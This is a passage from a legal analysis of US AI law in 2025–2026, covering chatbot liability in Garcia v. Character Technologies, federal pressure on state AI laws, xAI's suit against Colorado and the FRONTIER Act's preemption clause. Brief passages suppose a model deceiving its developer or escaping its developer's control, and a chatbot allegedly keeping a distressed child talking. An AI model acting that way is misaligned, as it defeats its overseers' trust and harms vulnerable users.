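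Companies can't freely choose the process that gives them more legal protection, because the FDA generally reserves full approval for the riskiest devices. A company can, however, influence which process applies through the medical uses it claims. Most AI devices on the market went through clearance, which is cheaper, so their makers generally lack the protection recognized in *Riegel*. Full approval also suits a catheter better than a model that its developer wants to retrain every month, although Congress has let the FDA approve plans for some changes in advance.

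How well this trade serves patients depends on the FDA's review. If the agency misses a dangerous flaw in an approved device, an injured patient may have no one to sue. A cleared device gets less federal scrutiny before sale, but a patient it injures has a better chance of compensation.

### Product, service, speech or someone else's content

Chatbot companies have no federal approval to rely on, so they have argued about how the law should classify chatbots. The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had talked for months with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversing with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging that the app's design was dangerous for children.

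Each possible label for a chatbot has a different effect on such a lawsuit.

| Label | Effect on a state claim | Position in *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The maker can be liable for a defective design without proof of carelessness | Accepted for claims about the app's design |
| Service | The injured person usually has to prove carelessness | Company's argument, which the judge did not accept |
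| Speech | The First Amendment may block liability for what the chatbot says | Judge not ready to decide |
| Another party's content | A federal statute, Section 230, may block the claim | Not part of the company's motion to dismiss |

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its features, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a chatbot that keeps a distressed child talking does so through its words, and the developer's design choices make those words more likely.

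Character Technologies also argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company has a serious argument, since people have a right to read books no matter who wrote them. But even if the output is speech, a court could still allow a claim about age checks, which concerns who can use the app rather than what it may express.

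The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and it doesn't bind other courts. The company's labels had failed to end the lawsuit early, and while the case was pending, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

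*Garcia* gives little evidence of the kind of arbitrage seen in Uber's move. The law was unclear, and the company argued for the categories that suited it after someone had sued, as almost any defendant would. Nothing in the ruling shows that the company had designed its app to fit one of those categories.

Section 230 protection would be the most valuable legal status for a chatbot developer. The 1996 statute protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state law. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not the network. A developer whose chatbot received the same protection could use it as a defence against many state claims across the country.

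The label fits chatbots poorly, because the protection doesn't cover anyone who is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. When a chatbot composes a new sentence, the company that built and trained it seems at least partly responsible for creating it. A developer has a better argument for protection if the chatbot only repeats a user's words or quotes a web page. On Character.AI, users write descriptions of the characters, but the company's model writes the replies.

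A developer may also have to choose between claiming Section 230 protection and claiming the output as its own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit considered a lawsuit over videos that TikTok's algorithm recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting a dangerous challenge. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them. On that reasoning, a chatbot developer that persuades a court the replies are its own speech can no longer argue that they came from someone else. It can avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did, but it would then need to win on the First Amendment question that Conway left open.

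## Attempts to displace state AI laws without an act of Congress

Section 230 can override state law because Congress enacted it. Congress has not passed a similar statute for AI models, so the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws with the powers it already has. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives federal agencies five tasks directed at state laws that conflict with that policy.

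The order only directs federal officials, so a developer that California sued under SB 53 couldn't use it as a defence.

| Agency | Task | Progress | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April; no ruling by 29 November | Power to sue, on grounds that the Constitution or a statute supplies |
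| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March | No list by 24 April | Power to study and advise on communications policy |
| Commerce Department | Deny leftover broadband money to states on the list | States still waiting for guidance on 30 September | Control over grants under a 2021 statute |
| FCC | Consider a federal AI reporting standard that preempts state laws | Deadline runs only from publication of the list | None that clearly covers AI models |
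| FTC | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | Proposed statement in July; still a proposal on 29 November | Section 5 of the FTC Act |

### The missing list

The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. LawAI, a legal research group, expected the list to include Colorado's 2024 act, which the order criticises. Six weeks after the deadline, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the list still hadn't appeared. In late November, Broadband Breakfast named the order, a legislative framework and the FTC's proposal as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It didn't mention a Commerce list or an FCC proceeding.

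The FCC would struggle to adopt a preemptive standard because no statute clearly gives it power over AI models. Such a standard has the weakest legal basis of the five tools for displacing state laws, but it could most directly affect the duties to report incidents and publish frameworks. This matters for safety because those duties are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Leftover broadband money

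In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme to pay for internet connections in places without good service. About $21 billion remains after the states' main round of awards. The order makes states with listed AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", which are for uses other than building networks. Agencies must also consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants, such as requiring a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

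The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, postponed its guidance in March (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In September it directed some of the $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service and put off guidance on other uses. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives a timetable of up to 277 days for that work, which would run until June 2027. It also cites an outside estimate that the new connections could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion to pressure the states with. Six senators asked for the missing guidance at the end of September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

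The threat to withhold broadband money has worked without a rule, and legislators facing it can't wait years to find out whether it is lawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* reports that Louisiana's AI bills stalled after the White House threatened the state's broadband money. It also reports that a California legislator withdrew a bill requiring $15 broadband plans because she feared losing $1.86 billion.

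If a state did sue, it would rely on the limits on conditional grants. Congress must state a condition clearly and relate it to the purpose of the grant, and it may not leave states without a real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it barred Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money if the state did not expand the programme.

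The rule against coercion probably won't help the states, since broadband grants are small compared with their budgets. A better objection is that Congress set the terms of this programme and didn't mention AI laws, so an agency can't add that condition on its own. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on a telecommunications consultant's blog, reports that some state attorneys general are willing to sue, and cites a legal analysis that rates their argument highly.

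The administration can reply that no state has a fixed right to the money, because the statute gives NTIA discretion over other uses of it. This argument has some merit, but discretion over how a state spends a grant doesn't extend to which laws the state passes. The administration can also argue that conflicting AI laws discourage the applications that make fast networks worthwhile. This argument is weak, because a law such as California's deadline for reporting a deceptive model has no obvious effect on laying cable in the state.

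A state can also accept federal money while contesting the conditions attached to it. In November, California accepted $1.4 billion for network construction while disputing federal conditions that critics feared would nullify its net neutrality law (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

### The FTC's deception theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would apply this ban to AI companies that obey certain state laws.

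Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the reasoning behind the proposal. Consumers generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions and recommendations, so a company may deceive them if it deliberately steers the outputs away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. In that case, the state law requires what federal law forbids, and federal law prevails.

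Suppose a lender buys a model that predicts which applicants will repay. The model rejects 30% of one racial group and 20% of another. To avoid liability under a state law on algorithmic discrimination, the developer adjusts it to reject 25% of each. On the FTC's theory, the lender expected the most accurate predictions and did not get them.

But the developer can obey both laws by telling the lender about the adjustment, because nobody is then deceived. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's target as companies that distort outputs towards *undisclosed* objectives, so the conflict would be unavoidable only if a state required the adjustment and also banned the company from disclosing it. Colorado's 2024 act did nearly the opposite by requiring developers to give deployers information about their systems. The adjustment might even make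 the model more accurate if the original gap came from bad data.

EPIC (2026) argued in its comments that the FTC had failed to show how obeying a state law deceives anyone, and that it has no power to preempt state laws. The second objection is strong, because a policy statement lacks the legal force of a regulation, and even a regulation might not override state law. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck down an FTC rule that overrode state restrictions on optometrists, because the FTC Act covers "persons" and a state acting as a sovereign isn't one. The FTC could avoid that ruling by suing companies instead of states, but a court would still have to accept that the companies had deceived someone.

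EFF (2026) and its co-signatories also objected on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. This objection is awkward for the administration, which accuses the states of controlling model outputs.

Colorado has repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the FTC's theory. The agency also objects to the replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The frontier safety laws are much harder to challenge under this theory because they require frameworks and reports, and don't require developers to change a model's answers.

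### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the 2024 act before it took effect on 30 June. The company made six constitutional claims. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, it argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. It also argued that the act regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated equal protection.

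In the equal protection claim, xAI argued that the act was itself discriminatory because its definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted practices meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) objected to the same exemption. It also argued that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which would push them to take race and sex into account.

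Although the executive order emphasises preemption and interstate commerce, the department relied on equal protection, which made it easy to join the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection suit if the attorney general certifies its public importance. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records that the judge let the department join the same day. The department would struggle to do the same against SB 53, because a developer would first need an equal protection claim against a law about catastrophic risk.

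Colorado could have replied that the exemption only left certain practices outside the act, and that ordinary civil rights law still applied to them. The claim about differences in outcomes was harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to race-conscious decisions. But no court considered either argument. On the day the federal government intervened, Weiser joined the plaintiffs in asking for a pause. According to Proskauer, the motion stated that he didn't intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until his office finished writing rules.

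A magistrate judge granted a revised version of the request on 27 April. Legislators introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and the governor signed it on 14 May. According to National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new law drops the discrimination duties central to the suit.

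The court's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers the replacement. It bars Weiser from starting any investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request, and hadn't done so when the Clearinghouse last updated its docket on 16 November.

If Colorado adopts its rules on 15 December, xAI must file by 12 January. If the court then rules on 1 April, the attorney general can't act on any violation before 16 April. Unless the court changes the order, he couldn't act against an employer that ignored the new law in February, even after the freeze ends. The order protects every company covered by the law, not only xAI.

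Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to give businesses more time, at least twelve months after the final rules. Crenshaw objected that Weiser's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. The court order, which is binding, already gives companies a delay of unknown length.

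### Pressure without a judgment

Colorado began retreating from its AI act before xAI sued. On 17 March, three weeks before the lawsuit, the governor's working group published a plan to narrow the act and delay it to January 2027, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Taft credits the act's replacement to several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and people worried about its cost. Colorado had also postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order.

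Federal pressure may still have contributed. Squire Patton Boggs names it as a partial cause, and the executive order came three months before the working group's plan. Local opposition was probably the main cause, but the threat from Washington made the original act harder to defend. The lawsuit's clearest effect is the freeze, which cut the chance of a state penalty (p in the earlier formula) to almost zero for a time, although no judge had ruled the law invalid.

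A settlement or a repeal also leaves the legal question open. Another state considering a similar law still doesn't know whether xAI's arguments would succeed, so the federal government can make the same threat again. An administration with a doubtful legal theory may therefore do better by avoiding a court ruling.

States have kept regulating AI despite the pressure. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June, six months after the order, that state regulation was increasing. Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following month. Louisiana's bills and Colorado's act suggest that threats work best on states whose leaders are already divided or that badly want the money.

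### The dormant Commerce Clause

In the executive order, the president also accuses some states of regulating beyond their borders. This is an argument under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress hasn't acted, so a developer can use it to challenge a state AI law without a federal AI statute.

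The Supreme Court narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine in *Ross*, the 2023 case on California's pork law. The pork producers conceded that the law didn't discriminate against other states but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with that effect. A developer therefore can't defeat a state AI law merely by showing that it affects models built in another state.

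The producers also argued that the law's burdens clearly outweighed its local benefits. They lost on this too, although five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six wanted to keep some form of balancing. One of the five, Justice Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges couldn't weigh the law's economic costs against its moral benefits.

Those votes give the administration its most promising argument. Developers can't easily train a separate model for every state, so a state that controls training may control the product nationwide. If two states demanded incompatible changes to a model, a developer might have to withdraw it from one state. The cost would be hardest on small companies. Courts should take this argument seriously if a state ever orders developers to retrain their models.

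The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois impose a much lighter burden. They treat local and out-of-state developers alike, apply most duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and let a developer use much the same framework in all three states. Their intended benefit is a lower risk of mass deaths. The states can also argue that Congress can replace their laws with a national standard if it finds the burden too high.

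### The First Amendment

Free speech arguments are a greater threat to the frontier laws, which depend on making companies write and publish things. Courts usually let governments require sellers to disclose plain facts about their products, but are stricter when a law demands opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its view of whether a model might help kill 50 people is also an opinion on a disputed subject.

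California would answer that SB 53 concerns the safety of the company's own product and lets the company choose its safety measures. The duty to file confidential incident reports is the easiest to defend, because these resemble the accident reports that many industries already send to regulators. The duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk is harder to defend. If courts struck down only the publication duties, officials would still learn about incidents, but outsiders couldn't see when a developer weakened its framework.

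xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law on disclosing information about training data, and a district judge refused to block it while the case continued. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A ruling from that court would bind federal trial courts in California, so it could matter more to SB 53 than any ruling in the Colorado case.

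### Voluntary federal review

A June 2026 order provides for voluntary federal review of frontier models. Joining the programme gives a developer no general protection from state law. Because the programme is voluntary, it imposes no federal duty that could conflict with a state one, and Congress hasn't given it a preemption clause like the one in the pesticide statute at issue in *Durnell*.

Suppose federal reviewers examine a model in February 2027 and raise no objections. In March, the model deceives its developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The developer still has to notify New York within 72 hours. If someone later sues for negligence, the review may help show that the developer was careful, but a jury could disagree.

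A developer could get some relief if a state accepted federal reporting standards in place of its own, as the frontier laws allow. A developer might also rely on SB 53's exception for federal contracts. If its agreement with the reviewing agency barred it from disclosing what the reviewers found, the developer could claim that it was excused from publishing those findings in California. The agency could prevent this by stating in every agreement that the developer may disclose anything state law requires.

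## The federal bills and their preemption clauses

Congress can protect developers from state law in ways an executive order can't. Members first proposed banning enforcement of state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Their later bills would replace some state duties with federal ones, but none had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What states could not do | How long | Federal safety duties for developers |
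|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulate AI development, or unduly burden lawful uses of AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Keep or pass laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Yes, mostly for three years |
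| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three subjects | No end date | Yes, with no end date |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | Fall below the federal minimum | Text still to come | Yes |

### From a moratorium to a framework

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a tax and spending bill. It covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with exceptions for criminal penalties and for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Even simple scoring software can be an automated decision system, so the moratorium would have blocked Colorado's 2024 act as well as laws on frontier models.

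Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money to fit the budget rules for that bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. That November, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. They gave up in early December, and President Trump signed his executive order days later.

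The order also told White House officials to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety and state governments' own use of AI. The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. It would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would also bar states from penalising a developer for other people's unlawful use of its model, such as a criminal's attack on a hospital's computers.

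The framework leaves Congress the hardest part of the drafting, which is defining how much burden on AI is too much. A court couldn't apply a ban on laws that "unduly burden" AI without knowing that limit.

Blackburn has drafted her own federal framework. Its full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty of care that would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Her objection in 2025 seems to have been to displacing state law without replacing it with federal protections.

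### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a House preemption bill, according to LawAI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In early June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act.

Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would not have let states "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. The words "continue in effect" cover existing laws.

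*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, divides those laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety acts in California, New York and Illinois, applying similar federal duties nationwide. It would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content, leaving only voluntary federal standards or a narrower federal duty that exempts smaller companies.

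The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override Illinois's act. That is hard to reconcile with section 121, because the act regulates development by covering how companies assess and control the models they are building. But the draft preserved laws on what happens when a developer deploys a model or afterwards, so Illinois could have defended parts of its act, and the duty to publish a report with each new model might have survived.

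The draft also preserved general laws and common-law claims, such as product liability suits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, as in the state acts, and a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, as in California.

The bar on state laws would have ended after three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the main federal duties would have ended then too. Preempted laws stay on the books, so California could then have resumed enforcing its act unless it had repealed it. A state that had repealed its law would have been left with neither that law nor the main federal duties in force.

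The draft had a strong whistleblower section with no end date. An employer that punished a worker for reporting a violation of federal AI law would have had to reinstate them and pay twice their lost wages. But the main federal duties would have expired after three years, leaving workers with fewer violations to report.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. According to an announcement on Capitol Releases, the preemption clause was narrowed because of seven weeks of feedback.

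The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it. The monetary thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10^26 operations | Report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
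| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

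In a copy of the FRONTIER Act on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website, the computing threshold appears as "10✖26", or 260 operations, which almost any AI model exceeds. The sponsors clearly mean 10^26, the figure in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill.

Because the bill counts AI spending, it can cover start-ups that the state acts treat as small. A company with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but in California it would be exempt from the framework duty because its revenue is below $500 million a year. Conversely, a company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $700 million on AI development over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill.

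The bill's definition of an affiliate covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. A large technology company that owned a developer directly could therefore argue that the developer's revenue and spending must be counted alone. Courts might reject such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

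A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system. This official could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. That is a serious weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous in 2029, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

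*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the office that would implement it in a single line of its definitions. The June draft would have given the work to an existing centre in the Commerce Department and authorised $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify an amount, but it lets the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of registration.

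### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year, whereas the state acts let each developer decide how demanding its framework should be.

An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had substantially followed its framework. The developer would choose the auditor and publish a redacted report under much the same rules as in Illinois.

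Unlike the state acts, the bill treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which would give officials much earlier warning. Unauthorised access to the weights and loss of control of a model would also count.

A developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. If someone's life were in immediate danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

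### Independent verification

The yearly audit would check whether a developer keeps its promises. For the very large developers, the bill adds a check on whether those promises are good enough, which no state act requires. An independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, would do this work. It would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report at least every six months.

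The IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO puts a model's expected benefits at $20 billion and the cost of a disaster at $1 trillion. The model would pass if the IVO thought the disaster had a 1% chance, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fail at 3%, which makes it $30 billion.

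No one can currently measure such a chance to within two percentage points, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's judgement. Many people would also object to a test that accepts a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, particularly if the company gets most of the benefit and the public bears most of the risk.

If a developer received an IVO's report on 1 March, it would have to describe its planned corrections by 15 March. The IVO would have another week to say whether they were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

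The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and might apply only to them. Congress should clarify whether developers must act on an IVO's assessment, because the assessment would be much weaker if they could ignore it.

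An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives it a good reason to be strict, but carelessness alone would not make it liable to people harmed in a catastrophe. They could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

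### Emergency orders

If an IVO found that a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model, with or without a warning from an IVO.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue it before the developer had a chance to respond. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

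The timetable is tight for the government. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer could wait until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have until 10 April to decide, and the provisional order would expire on 15 April. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, so there might be just five days to do it. If the Secretary missed that deadline, he or she couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

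An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. The order would not bind an unconnected company that had already copied the restricted model's abilities.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit applies to federal officials and doesn't mention the states. LawAI has argued that it is a serious problem, and one Congress should fix, when the government uses legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and gives the company no due process.

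### Penalties and state attorneys general

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A developer that reported a theft ten days late could owe $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and IVO reports, and could then sue developers for breaking the federal rules. A state would therefore keep a real role in enforcement even if its own act were preempted, but it couldn't change the standards it enforced.

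The federal government could also take over a state's case. If the US attorney general sued first, states couldn't sue the same company over the same violations. If a state sued first, its case would stop as soon as the US attorney general sued, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. For example, if California sought $30 million from a developer and the federal government then sued and accepted a binding judgment for $500,000, California couldn't resume its case for the rest.

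### The three preempted subjects

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three subjects:

- disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reporting safety incidents to governments

The subjects listed in section 9 cover much less than the June draft's ban on laws about model development. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, whether or not the data relates to catastrophic risk. The June draft would have preempted it, but section 9 probably would not. Colorado's new law on automated decisions should survive for the same reason.

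Section 9, the preemption clause, also applies more broadly than the bill's duties. The duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state therefore couldn't require a safety framework from a company whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, even though the company would have no federal duty to write one. This gap would widen if the Under Secretary raised the thresholds.

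States would have some room to write laws that the clause doesn't preempt. Like the state acts, the bill treats a risk to people as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50. Read literally, section 9 would let a state require developers to disclose risks that could kill between 10 and 50 people. Developers would argue that the state was regulating the same safety work under another name, and a court might agree.

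Section 9 also doesn't mention laws that forbid developers to release unreasonably dangerous models. A state couldn't require a licence before release, because the second subject includes any certification or approval connected with catastrophic risk. But the state could argue that a ban on such releases, enforced in court after a violation, falls outside all three subjects because it requires no disclosure, audit or incident report.

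A developer would then argue implied preemption, saying that the ban could still be an obstacle to federal policy, as in *Geier*, because Congress would have given the Secretary of Commerce a carefully limited power over dangerous models. The state could answer that Congress listed three subjects and left this one out. The state has the better argument on the text, but the developer's argument would be serious.

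State whistleblower protections are also likely to survive, because section 9 covers disclosures made "by a developer", while California and Illinois protect disclosures by employees. The state protections matter because the FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's whistleblower section, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another online commentary on the bill, points out that anyone could report an incident to the Under Secretary, but an employee who did so would have no federal protection from being fired for it.

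### What "new substantive obligations" means

The bill doesn't define "new substantive obligations", and whether it preempts three state acts may depend on what "new" means. The word could refer to obligations that states create after the federal act becomes law, to those that go beyond the federal duties, or to any that developers wouldn't have under general law.

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California's and New York's acts would already be in force, and Illinois's audit duty would begin six months later.

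| Meaning of "new" | California's and New York's duties | Illinois's audit from January 2028 | A stricter state law passed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created after the federal act | Survive | Disputed, because the act is old but the duty hasn't begun | Preempted |
| Beyond the federal duties | Survive where they match | Survives where it matches | Preempted |
| Not required by general law | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted |

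The sponsors favour the last result. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at state frontier-safety statutes such as the California, New York and Illinois acts. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* concludes from this summary that the bill would displace them. But the LessWrong post describes section 9 as stopping states from *passing* new laws, so the two readings differ on whether the clause would remove the main AI safety laws in the country.

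The text supports the states more than the summary does. In ordinary English, a duty that has applied since January 2026 isn't new in July 2027. The June draft expressly covered laws that "continue in effect", and the sponsors removed those words. Judges often treat such a change as deliberate, although they give less weight to drafts that Congress never voted on.

The bill's timetable also supports the states' position. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system. If section 9 displaced existing state acts, developers could spend months with neither set of duties fully in force. Congress could choose that result, but a court should require clearer wording before concluding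 that it did.

Developers can reply that states may not "adopt or *enforce*" the forbidden laws, and that a ban on adopting them would be enough if the clause covered only future laws. But a ban on enforcement would still be useful if a state passed a forbidden law anyway. Their stronger argument is that Congress would be unlikely to write detailed national rules based closely on three state acts and leave all three in place. Obernolte's office supports this by describing the aim as a "uniform national standard" that prevents a patchwork of state rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

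The sponsors could end this argument with one sentence, either by naming the three acts in section 9 or by limiting the clause to laws that states adopt after a stated date. If they do neither, developers and states will probably spend years in court over the meaning of one adjective, as Kalshi and the states have over the definition of a swap.

### What the savings clauses keep

Section 9 also lists four kinds of state law that it leaves alone. States could still:

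- apply general laws that don't target AI developers
- regulate how deployers and users employ AI systems
- protect minors from harms that arise from using AI
- set rules for state governments' own purchases and use of AI

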